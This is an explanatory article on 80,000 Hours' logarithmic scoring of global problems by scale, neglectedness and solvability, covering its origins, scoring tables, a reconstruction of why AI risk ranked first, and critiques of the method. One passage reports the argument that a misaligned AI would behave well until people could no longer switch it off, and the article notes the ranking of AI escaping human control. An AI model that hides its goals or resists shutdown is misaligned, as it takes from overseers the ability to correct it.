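# 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scoring of global problems

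## What the scores measure and how they are calculated

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can through their work. In its current strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) focuses mainly on dangers from advanced AI, which it considers by far the most pressing problems in the world. Its rankings grew out of a method for comparing very different problems, such as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war, on three factors: scale (how much good solving the whole problem would do), neglectedness (how few people or dollars already go towards it) and solvability (what share of it a doubling of effort would solve). In the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours gave each factor a number, added the numbers and published the totals, with risks from AI at the top. It has since stopped publishing scores and now ranks problems by judgement, still using the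 same three factors.

*How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, defines the most pressing problems as those where an extra year of work would have the greatest impact. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "pressing" because it depends on marginal good, the expected good that one more person or dollar does, given what others already spend. A terrible problem can therefore rank low. For example, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300. Large funders such as Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, then took most of those opportunities, so an extra dollar now does less good even though vaccines matter as much as before. The cheapest life-saving programmes today cost around $3,000 per life.

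This is a sensible question for someone choosing a career, since no single person decides how the world divides its effort. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* argues that individuals should look for the biggest gaps in existing work and help fill them.

### From an informal checklist to a formula

The three factors are older than the scores. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed them around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project to find giving opportunities for large donors. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) explained that it had switched from looking for the best charities or projects to looking for the best causes. It wanted causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* listed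 the criteria as importance, tractability and crowdedness.

He made rough estimates of the importance of several causes, but he had no formula for combining the three criteria. He thought he could distinguish between enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas, but had limited confidence even in that. His rule was to favour causes that stood out on one criterion and did well on the other two.

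This general approach is called the ITN framework, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and kept the three criteria, according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It still applies them informally. Its staff report in *Strategic Cause Selection* that they have come to put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which they find hard to judge over the medium term.

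The mathematics came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group. He was estimating the value of funding research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he let z be the total resources invested so far and supposed that one more dollar buys a k/z chance of a solution this year. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the extra dollar is worth kB/z. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the GiveWell and 80,000 Hours checklist, and he took the match as some evidence that the checklist was robust.

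Cotton-Barratt's model helped most with tractability, because nobody had previously had a clear way to quantify it. In the model, k = p / ln(y/z), where z is total investment so far and p is the probability of success by the time total investment reaches y. If a problem has a 50% chance of being solved by the time total investment reaches a thousand times its current level, k is 0.5 / 6.9, or roughly 1/14. Cotton-Barratt applied a close variant, which uses annual spending instead of spending to date, to nuclear fusion. He assumed $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by a hundredfold increase in resources, which gave $22 of expected benefit per extra dollar.

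In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt gave a version that applies to any problem, whether or not it involves research. He started with the value of a little extra work and inserted quantities that cancel out, splitting that value into pieces. He called this step mathematically trivial. It is useful because each piece is easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours published the organisation's own quantitative version in April 2016, according to the reference entry *ITN framework*. Effective Altruism Concepts' summary, *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, shows that this version already added logarithmic scores. However, solvability was a qualitative grade with no units, so multiplying it by the other two factors did not strictly produce an amount of good per person.

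*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (February 2017) fixed this by redefining solvability as the percentage of the problem that people should expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. 80,000 Hours suggested that a doubling might cut the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. The new definition made the model "mathematically clean", although solvability was still difficult to quantify. The organisation also limited neglectedness to resources that people spend with the intention of solving the problem, lowered the value it gave to economic growth in rich countries, and added a separate measure for growth in poor ones. It credited Cotton-Barratt in particular for help with the design.

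### Three ratios that cancel

Since the rewrite, each factor has been a ratio with units.

| Factor | Ratio | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done / % of problem solved | How much better would the world be without the problem? |
| Solvability | % of problem solved / % increase in resources | What share would a doubling of effort solve? |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources / extra person or dollar | How much does one newcomer add, proportionally, to the existing effort? |

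In the product, "% of problem solved" appears once below the line and once above it, and so does "% increase in resources". Both drop out:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person or dollar) = good done / extra person or dollar

What remains is marginal good, the quantity the method was after from the start.

Neglectedness depends on the percentage by which one more person increases the number working on a problem. An extra person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 people, but only a 0.01% increase in a field of 10,000. That person therefore does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field, if a given percentage increase does equal good in both. This condition relies on logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of a problem.

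All three ratios have to describe the same problem. Measuring the harm from all disease but counting only the people working on malaria gives a very high but meaningless total. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the current version of Wiblin's article, also warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to score higher than broad ones. "Combating malaria" will therefore look more pressing than "global health", and a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining its scope.

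### From multiplication to addition

The scores are logarithms because problems differ by such large factors that the raw numbers are awkward to compare and multiply. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Adding the logarithms of the three ratios gives the logarithm of their product, because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C.

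A difference of two points represents a factor of 10, so one point represents a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). A four-point lead represents a factor of 100, and a six-point lead a factor of 1,000. 80,000 Hours compares its scale to the Richter scale for earthquakes, but one point on that scale represents a factor of 10.

A comparison from Coefficient Giving shows how the addition works. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and receives roughly 100 times as much research funding. With deaths as the measure of scale, cancer scores 1.8 points higher on scale but 4 points lower on neglectedness. If the two diseases are equally solvable, tuberculosis scores 2.2 points higher overall, a factor of 12.5 (100 divided by 8).

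### The scoring tables

Scale is the hardest factor to express in one unit, because problems do different kinds of harm. 80,000 Hours therefore uses yardsticks, which are measurable stand-ins for the good done. Its *Yardsticks* (2014) compares them to school grades, which people know are an imperfect measure of education but use because they need some basis for comparison. One yardstick is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health. Each row of the scale table treats amounts on several yardsticks as equal.

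| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk | Added world output per year | Added income for the poorest 2 billion | QALYs saved per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | | Remove all danger from nuclear war and from pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 1 billion | End extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $30 billion | 10 million | Raise aid by a third, as cash transfers |
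| 8 | 0.001% | $100 billion | $3 billion | 1 million | Lift limits on land use in the biggest US cities |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $10 billion | $300 million | 100,000 | Spare US teachers 5 minutes of red tape a day |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | $30 million | 10,000 | Identify all risky asteroids |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $100 million | $3 million | 1,000 | Turn 10,000 people vegan |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $10 million | $300,000 | 100 | Save 3 lives |

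Reading across a row of the table gives the exchange rates between measures of scale. A dollar of income for the world's poorest 2 billion people counts for about 33 times as much as a dollar of world output, and a QALY counts for as much as $100,000 of output. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion QALYs every year. 80,000 Hours describes these rates as its own considered judgement calls and says the reasoning behind them is hard to make explicit. It trusts the table most for comparing problems measured in the same column. Someone with different values can substitute another definition of scale and keep the arithmetic.

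When a problem does several kinds of harm, 80,000 Hours scores only the column with the largest effect. Leaving out the other columns lowers the score very little. For example, a problem that scores 12 on extinction risk and 10 on health would score 12.1 rather than 12 if the two amounts were added before taking the logarithm.

Neglectedness scores run from 0 to 12. 80,000 Hours confusingly labels this column "Crowdedness Score", although a high score means the field is nearly empty.

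| Neglectedness score | Direct spending per year | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Up to $100,000 | At most 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

The neglectedness score counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. For example, few institutes study how to prevent the physical causes of ageing, but biomedical research in general is far larger and probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours leaves that indirect work out of the neglectedness score because it is so hard to measure, and considers it under solvability instead. If other researchers have already tried many of the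 promising approaches, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower.

Where the columns disagree, the lowest score applies, because that column holds most of the resources. In its example of this rule, the article mistakenly gives a score of 4 to a problem that receives $10 billion a year and has 1,000 full-time staff, on the grounds that the money dominates. In the table, $10 billion corresponds to a score of 2, and $1 billion to a score of 4. The rule still holds, but anyone who copied the example would make a crowded problem look ten times more neglected than it is.

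Even an obscure problem usually has someone working on it, so 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is already going towards any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. In practice, this assumption caps the neglectedness score at 10.

Solvability has the shortest of the three ranges.

| Solvability score | Share of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve |
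|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.01% |

The share of the problem solved is an expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem, for example by inventing a vaccine, earns the same 6 points as a programme certain to solve a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours considers this typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future, whereas existing staff and budgets can be counted. Estimates for global health can draw on the record of past programmes against HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. For problems that need new techniques, the score is usually a judgement call, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

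An optional fourth score, for personal fit, runs from 0 to 4. It depends on the person choosing a problem, and 80,000 Hours does not include it in its problem profiles. Someone who is exceptionally well suited to a field and could lead it scores 4, someone with a reasonable fit scores 2, and someone with no relevant skills or no hope of being motivated scores 0. The full range represents a factor of 100, in line with 80,000 Hours' statement that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Fit matters less for people who plan to donate, because they contribute money rather than their particular skills.

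### A worked example

A hypothetical disease that causes the loss of 1 billion QALYs a year worldwide would score 14 for scale in the tables. If 100 people worked on it full time and no other input was larger, it would score 8 for neglectedness. If experts expected that doubling the number of people would solve 10% of the problem, it would score 6 for solvability. Its total score would be 28.

The score can be checked against the raw numbers, without logarithms. Doubling the effort takes 100 more people and solves 10% of the problem, which saves 100 million QALYs a year. Each additional person therefore accounts for 1 million QALYs a year. 80,000 Hours' table for converting total scores back into impact gives the same figure for a score of 28.

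| Total score | One extra person saves | Or cuts existential risk by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 million QALYs per year | 0.001% |
| 24 | 10,000 QALYs per year | 0.00001% |
| 20 | 100 QALYs per year (2 lives) | 0.0000001% |

Existential risk, in the last column, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The figures in that column are also consistent. A problem with a 1% risk of extinction also scores 14 for scale, and with the same staff and solvability each extra person would remove 0.001%. For totals between the rows, the tables imply the formula QALYs per extra person per year = 10^((total − 16) / 2), so a total of 16 means one healthy year of life for each year of work. The neglectedness table equates one full-time worker with $100,000 a year, so the invented disease, at 28, would offer 10 QALYs per dollar.

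Dividing by 100 treats all the newcomers as equally productive. If returns are logarithmic, the first would achieve about 1.4 times the average, because newcomers take the best opportunities first. This difference is a third of a point on the scoring scale, well within the error that 80,000 Hours expects in its totals.

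## How AI risk came to rank first

Risks from AI scored 27, one point less than the invented disease and more than any other problem on 80,000 Hours' list. The organisation's staff first came across the arguments about AI risk in 2009 and were sceptical. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours dates its change of view to 2016, when an AI system mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. By then, the organisation had scored ten problems. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI came out over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which ranked last.

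### The 2017 profile

Wiblin made the full case in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017). He argued that machines might overtake human intelligence this century, and that nobody knew how to make such a machine pursue what people want. A system with slightly wrong goals could do enormous damage, and would have reason to behave well until people could no longer switch it off.

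Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years at between 1 and 10%, and scored scale at 15. In the scoring table, a 1% risk earns 14 points and a 10% risk earns 16, so 15 corresponds to about 3.2%. He scored neglectedness at 8, because the field had about $10 million of funding a year and fewer than 100 people working in it. He scored solvability at 4, because he expected doubling the effort to reduce the risk by around 1%.

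The total of 27 matches a direct calculation. Doubling the effort removes 1% of a 3.2% risk, or 0.032 percentage points. Divided among 100 new people, that is about 0.0003 percentage points each, or one chance in 300,000 of preventing the catastrophe. The conversion table gives 0.001% for a total of 28, and one point less divides that by 3.2, which also gives about 0.0003%.

The three inputs rest on very different evidence. Neglectedness has the firmest, because Wiblin could count budgets. These were $3 million in 2015 and a projected $9 million in 2017, compared with more than 100 times as much for speeding up AI. His evidence for scale was interviews with specialists, several of whom worked on the problem or funded it, and he published no calculation behind the 1 to 10%. He also scored a "serious catastrophe" in a column that measures extinction risk. If only one such catastrophe in ten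 led to extinction, the scale score would fall by two points. He published no calculation behind the 1% for solvability either, and wrote in the same profile that progress might be fast or slow.

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff objected that the risk estimate was speculation, which is a fair complaint because the number was unexplained. Sadoff also called a 1% reduction negligible and the problem "utterly unsolvable", but this objection considers solvability alone. At 80,000 Hours' exchange rates, cutting the risk by 1% is worth 32 million QALYs a year for an extra $10 million a year, or about three healthy years per dollar. That result depends on the size of the risk and on the exchange rate, and a small solvability score does little to undermine it.

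### How the other problems scored

Health in poor countries scored 21. Extreme climate change, smoking in the developing world and land use reform (loosening the rules that stop cities from building more housing) each scored 20. On this scale, AI risk's six-point lead over health is a factor of 1,000, so one more person working on AI risk would do as much good as 1,000 more working on health in poor countries. The optional score for personal fit was at most four points, so it could not close that gap. Taken literally, the scores meant that someone with no relevant skills should have chosen AI over a health career in which they could lead the field.

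80,000 Hours has removed the component scores from its profiles, but the remaining inputs are enough to reconstruct several. 80,000 Hours' *Global health* estimates that easily preventable diseases in the least developed countries and India cause the loss of 200 to 500 million disability-adjusted life years annually, each roughly one year of healthy life. That gives a scale score of about 13. Health spending there is about $300 billion a year. The neglectedness table ends at $100 billion, which scores 0, and extending it would give −1.

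The published total of 21 implies the maximum solvability score of 8, added to 13 for scale and 0 for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that most of the proven treatments cost less than $1,000 per healthy year gained. If costs stayed that low, another $300 billion could buy at least 300 million healthy years, roughly the whole burden, which is enough for an 8. With −1 for neglectedness the total would be 20, so cutting the table off at zero makes health work look about three times better than the inputs imply.

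This total of 21 implies a cost of about $320 per healthy year, which can be checked against real programmes. The treatments in the profile range from under $100 to around $1,000 per healthy year. The equivalent figure for AI is about 32 cents, and there is no completed programme to compare it with.

80,000 Hours' *Land use reform* puts the economic gain at about $100 billion, which gives a scale score of 8, and spending at at least $100 million a year, which gives a neglectedness score of 6. Out of a total score of 20, that leaves 6 for solvability. However, a note in the same profile puts spending at over $10 million and staff at 100 or more, which would raise neglectedness to 8 and lower solvability to 4.

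| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Health in poor countries | 13 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Land use reform | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Factory farming | 10 | 6 to 8 | about 4 | 20 to 22 |

The AI row is as 80,000 Hours published it. The other rows combine its published figures with the reconstruction above, and the total for factory farming is the sum of its parts. Climate change scored only 2 for neglectedness, which leaves 18 of its 20 points for scale and solvability together. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), a critique by an outside reader, proposed raising neglectedness to 4 and the total to 24, which would make climate work look 100 times more valuable.

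### What put AI ahead

The reason for AI's lead varied with the problem it was compared to. AI scored seven points higher than climate change, and six of those points came from neglectedness. Compared with health in poor countries, AI gained two points on scale and eight on neglectedness, and lost four on solvability. Scale was the deciding factor only against problems that few people were working on, such as land use reform and factory farming. Solvability can affect the ranking less because its scores span four powers of ten in the scoring tables, compared with eight for scale and six for neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the real range for solvability at only two or three powers of ten.

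OmariZi, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, was puzzled by the comparison between AI risk and factory farming because the verbal ratings for the two problems looked much alike. 80,000 Hours replied that it rated them similarly on neglectedness and solvability but thought AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. By then it put the AI risk at about 10%, and it thought ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by only 0.01 to 0.1%.

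The value assigned to the future therefore matters a great deal. At the scale table's rate of 1 billion QALYs a year for each percentage point of extinction risk, the whole future is worth 100 billion QALYs a year. If that yearly benefit lasts for a century, the period in Wiblin's risk estimate, it adds up to 10 trillion QALYs, or 8 billion people living in full health for 1,250 years.

This figure is surprisingly low for an organisation that cares so much about future generations. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours illustrates the stakes with 100 million years of future human history. Using that timespan in the table, with the population held at 8 billion, would add nearly ten points to AI's scale score.

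The philosopher David Thorstad disputes such astronomical values. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) considers a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. Surviving the current century secures an expected value of v/r, including the current century. If the risk is 20% per century, that equals the value of five centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v, so even removing all of it adds only one century's value, because the risk in later centuries remains. The future becomes astronomically valuable only if the risk falls sharply after the present period and stays low, and Thorstad thinks that claim needs much stronger arguments than people have given.

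His objection weakens the 100-million-year figure more than it weakens the published scores. In his model, the 12.5 centuries implied by the scale table correspond to a constant risk of 8% per century. Raising that risk to 20% would divide the value of preventing extinction by 2.5 and lower AI's total score by less than one point.

AI risk would still have scored higher than health in poor countries if future generations had been given no weight. As an illustration, a 3.2% risk of death for 8 billion people with 40 healthy years left each is an expected loss of about 10 billion QALYs, or about 100 million a year over a century. That lowers AI's scale score from 15 to 12 and its total from 27 to 24, which cuts its lead from six points to three.

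The value placed on animals can change the order more easily. A scale score of 10 equates ending factory farming with saving 10 million QALYs a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that around a trillion animals die in factory farms annually, so at that score, sparing 100,000 animals counts as much as one healthy human year. With 7 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, factory farming would need a scale score of 16 to match AI's total. Sparing 100 animals would then count as much as one healthy human year. Someone who finds 100 animals per healthy human year reasonable should have ranked the two problems equally in 2017.

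People who already worried about extinction also disagreed with one another. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, plotted the scores in three dimensions and gave his own ranking in *Best problems to work on?*. For humanity as a whole, he ranked nuclear war first among the existential risks, biotechnology second and AI third, but he thought AI might come first for research groups like his own. He considered nuclear war more urgent because it could happen at any time, though none of the three factors measures urgency directly.

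### The ranking since 2017

AI has kept its rank while 80,000 Hours' estimates and methods have changed. In its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the organisation estimated a risk of around 10% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. It noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. A difference between 0.5% and 50% is a factor of 100, or four points on the scale score. Spending on reducing the worst risks from AI had reached around $50 million in 2020.

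80,000 Hours now ranks problems without scores, according to a staff member's description in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. One person, after considering other people's views, has an outsized influence on the result and starts from the previous list. The rankings from the years when 80,000 Hours used scores therefore still have some influence on the current one.

Factory farming made the biggest recent rise in the rankings when *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved it up among the top problems in the world. 80,000 Hours still considered it less pressing than existential risks with "single or even double-digit chances" of catastrophe this century, such as AI. By then it had also stopped expecting much long-term benefit from work on factory farming, so the case for that work now rests more on the suffering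 itself. The earlier scale estimate was expressed as a gain in the future's value, whereas 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* includes a guess that the problem has no substantial impact on the very long-term future.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people navigate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn a wide range of tasks as people do. Two months later, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new profile near the top of the list, on people using AI to seize power. The organisation also removed "meta" problems from the list. These had included promoting effective altruism and research on priorities, the only two areas besides AI that it labelled "recommended" in 2016.

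80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* currently ranks AI systems that escape human control first, followed by AI-enabled power grabs and then catastrophic pandemics. Factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower. 80,000 Hours warns that it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its views on them are unlikely to stay current. This makes AI's first place weaker evidence than it was in 2017, because the organisation now updates only the AI side of the comparison.

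### Scoring AI with current figures

Much of AI's original lead came from its neglectedness, but the field has since grown. In the 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend and limiting the damage if they do not. That is ten times the 2017 figure and lowers the neglectedness score from 8 to 6. For AI risks of every kind, 80,000 Hours estimates a total of fewer than 10,000 people. The table assigns a score of 4 to a problem with 10,000 people working on it, so if the score depends on staff numbers, AI risks as a whole should score at least a little above 4.

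The following scores are illustrations, and 80,000 Hours has not published them. They keep solvability at 4.

| Case | Scale | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 profile | 15 | 8 | 27 |
| 2017 risk, 1,000 people | 15 | 6 | 25 |
| 10% risk, 10,000 people | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| 10% risk, 10,000 people, only those now alive count | 13 | 4 | 21 |

The 10% estimate covers existential catastrophes from AI in general, so it should be paired with the larger workforce. Pairing it with the 1,000 people working on alignment and control would give a score of 26 but break the rule that all three factors must describe the same problem.

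Counting spending could lower these totals further, because the neglectedness score comes from whichever column gives the lowest result. The $50 million spent in 2020 would score 6.6, slightly higher than a staff of 1,000. But the table assumes that a full-time worker costs $100,000 a year. If each of the 1,000 people cost $300,000 in salary, computing power and overheads, spending would be $300 million and the neglectedness score would be about 5. If spending reached $1 billion, the score would be 4, whatever the headcount.

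On these figures, AI stays ahead of health in poor countries as long as future generations count, but its lead falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 30. If only people now alive count, the two problems tie at 21. 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics are plausibly still its top issues on that narrower view, provided AGI is transformative and arrives as soon as 2030. The early date matters because, if all the danger falls within ten years instead of a hundred, people have to keep up the work for only a tenth as long to get the same benefit. This adds two points to AI's score and puts it ahead again, at 23.

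Ranking AI above pandemics is harder to justify by neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1 to 2 billion a year, which gives a neglectedness score between 3.4 and 4, close to the score for all AI risks. AI's higher rank now has to come from scale or solvability, and 80,000 Hours' career guide describes pandemics as unusually solvable.

The growth of the field is also weak evidence about whether the original solvability score was right. Going from 100 people to 1,000 takes just over three doublings, which at 1% each should have removed about 3% of the risk. Over the same period, 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk roughly tripled, from about 3.2% to 10%. Changes in its researchers' views of AI moved the estimate far more than the extra work was predicted to.

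## Whether the three factors can be scored separately

The three scores can be added even if the factors are not independent (for example, if large problems are always harder to solve than small ones), because marginal good equals the product of the three ratios by definition. Estimating each ratio separately is difficult, though, because one fact can influence several scores and uncertainty about one factor often goes with uncertainty about another.

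### What the algebra guarantees

Critics have objected that "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" are pointless because both cancel when the three factors are multiplied, so any other quantity would work just as well. For example, someone could multiply the good done per French lighthouse by the number of French lighthouses per dollar, and the lighthouses would cancel too.

The algebra allows a factor such as the good done per lighthouse, but nobody could estimate it. People can look up budgets, and they can often say roughly how much harm a problem does, even when they have no idea what one more dollar would achieve.

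Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that the product of the three factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but doubts that people typically apply them that way. People ordinarily use the factors as rough signs that a problem is promising.

The strict definitions are also demanding, because a scorer must settle how much effort a doubling would add before scoring solvability. Suppose each extra $10 million a year solves another 1% of a problem. Someone who believes current spending is $10 million would give it 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. Someone who believes spending is $100 million would give it 6 and 6, because a doubling now means ten times as much money. Both reach 12, so a mistake about the budget doesn't change the total if the scorer uses the same budget for both factors. If the second person copied the solvability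 score of 4 from the first, extra work on the problem would look a tenth as effective as it is.

The formula fails for a problem that receives no spending, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase on zero. Neglectedness becomes infinite, and solvability becomes zero or undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this in practice by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million. Where spending really is zero, a scorer can combine neglectedness and solvability into a single estimate of the share of the problem solved per extra dollar. Most people never face this case, since their own contribution is small compared with what others already do.

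### How one fact can count several times

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting. Neglect is the most likely cause. A neglected problem stays large because nobody has dealt with it, and it looks easy because nobody has tried the best approaches, so a scorer could count its neglect under all three factors.

Suppose two equally difficult problems have 100 and 10,000 people working on them. The smaller field scores four points higher on neglectedness. That difference already accounts for the easy opportunities left in the smaller field. If the scorer also adds two points to its solvability because of those opportunities, the smaller field will look 1,000 times better instead of 100 times.

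One remedy is to rate each factor while holding the others fixed. Raters would then score solvability by how easy the problem is compared with equally neglected problems, and scale by how bad the problem would be if nobody were doing anything about it.

In the quantitative version, the scale question measures the original problem instead of what remains, so solvability has to be measured against the original problem too. For example, suppose a disease would destroy 10 million QALYs a year without vaccines but now destroys 100,000. The original burden scores 10 and the remaining burden scores 6. If doubling the effort would remove 10% of the remaining harm, which is 0.1% of the original harm, solvability scores 6 against the remaining burden and 2 against the original. Scale and solvability add up to 12 when both use the same burden. Combining the scale score for the original burden with the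 solvability score for the remaining burden gives 16, which represents a value a hundred times too high.

80,000 Hours considers neglect a good sign only when other people neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. Ageing research is a small field partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Their view helps explain the field's high neglectedness score, but it is also a reason to give the problem a low solvability score. Anyone who looks only at budgets will miss this connection.

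### Estimating marginal good directly

Some critics would skip the factors wherever possible and estimate directly what an extra dollar would achieve. Knowing all three ratios would give the same answer, but there may be a quicker way to find it. For example, Britain's National Health Service has traditionally considered about £20,000 a reasonable price for one year of healthy life, while the cheapest programmes in poor countries save a life for around $3,000. A donor can conclude that money does more good abroad without knowing the total burden of disease or total health spending in either place. The donor also does not need to assume that returns diminish or to measure neglect, although neglect helps to explain the difference in cost.

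80,000 Hours agrees that this approach is sensible when good data exist and the outcomes are comparable. It developed its own method for cases where these conditions don't hold, such as political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions. Defenders of the method add that it is easier to estimate, for example, how much of the AI safety problem a doubling of the field would solve than how much $1,000 would solve.

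That defence is only partly convincing, because both questions require some idea of how much work the whole problem needs. Splitting the estimate for AI risk into parts let readers see that Wiblin's 1% for solvability was a guess, but it did not make the guess better informed.

The scorer can also compromise by first ranking problems on scale relative to existing resources, then considering what else makes progress easy or hard, such as political opposition, financial incentives and the need for coordination. For instance, nuclear power is more neglected than renewable energy as a response to climate change, but arguably less popular at any level of spending. This approach produces no total score and leaves many close comparisons undecided, which is fair because the scorer knows so little at that stage.

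### When uncertain factors move together

The total can be wrong even if the expected value of each factor is right. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability* (2020) points out that when the factors are correlated, the expected value of their product generally differs from the product of their expected values. AI is one of its examples, since the power of future AI systems probably affects both how much damage they could do and how hard that damage is to prevent.

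The table shows two illustrations, each with two equally likely cases. The results are the expected cut in risk from doubling effort.

| First case | Second case | True expected cut | Product of the averages | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, 0.1% solvable | 0.1% risk, 10% solvable | 0.01 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points | 2.8 points too high |
| 10% risk, 10% solvable | 0.1% risk, 0.1% solvable | 0.50 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points | 0.6 points too low |

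In the first row, a doubling removes 0.01 percentage points of risk whichever case is true. But the average risk and the average solvability are both 5.05%, and multiplying them gives about 0.26%, which is 26 times too high. On the logarithmic scale, that is an error of 2.8 points, nearly half of AI's six-point lead over health in poor countries in 2017.

The second row shows the opposite error, which is smaller. With two equally likely cases, multiplying the averages can understate the answer by at most a factor of two, but can overstate it by any factor.

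Averaging the scores instead of the raw numbers does not solve the problem. It gives the right answer in the first row only because both cases have the same total, and in the second row its answer is 3.4 points too low. The reliable method is to multiply the factors within each case and then average the results.

The error stays small if only one factor is very uncertain. If solvability is certain to lie between 0.5% and 2%, with an average of 1%, the true answer is between half and twice the simple product, or within 0.6 points of it, however strong the correlation. This helps little with AI, because its scale and solvability are both very uncertain.

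Neglectedness also becomes uncertain if it includes future work. The larger or more solvable a problem turns out to be, the more people will probably work on it later, so a scorer who counts only today's staff could overrate problems that are about to attract many more people.

### Why the scores suit logarithmic returns

Let X be the percentage of a problem solved and W the resources spent on it. The progress from one more dollar is dX/dW. Multiplying and dividing by W splits this into two parts:

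dX/dW = (W × dX/dW) × (1/W)

The first bracket is solvability, the progress from a given proportional increase in resources. The second is neglectedness, because one extra dollar increases a budget of W dollars by the fraction 1/W. This split works for any pattern of returns.

Logarithmic returns are special because they keep solvability constant. If X = a log W, using natural logarithms, then dX/dW = a/W. Multiplying by W gives solvability, a, which does not depend on past spending. As the field grows, the neglectedness score therefore captures the whole decline in the value of an extra dollar.

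With square-root returns, X = b√W and dX/dW = b/(2√W). Solvability is then b√W/2, which rises as the field grows. The next table shows how the scores change when resources grow tenfold.

| Returns | Change in neglectedness | Change in solvability | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Square-root | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Linear | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If returns are linear, the thousandth worker achieves as much as the first, so crowding is no reason to avoid a problem. A scorer who lowers neglectedness as a field grows but leaves solvability unchanged is assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without realising it. Keeping AI's solvability at 4 as the field grew from 100 people to 1,000 relies on the same assumption. With square-root returns, solvability would have risen to 5, and AI's total on the 2017 risk estimate would have fallen from 27 to 26 instead of 25.

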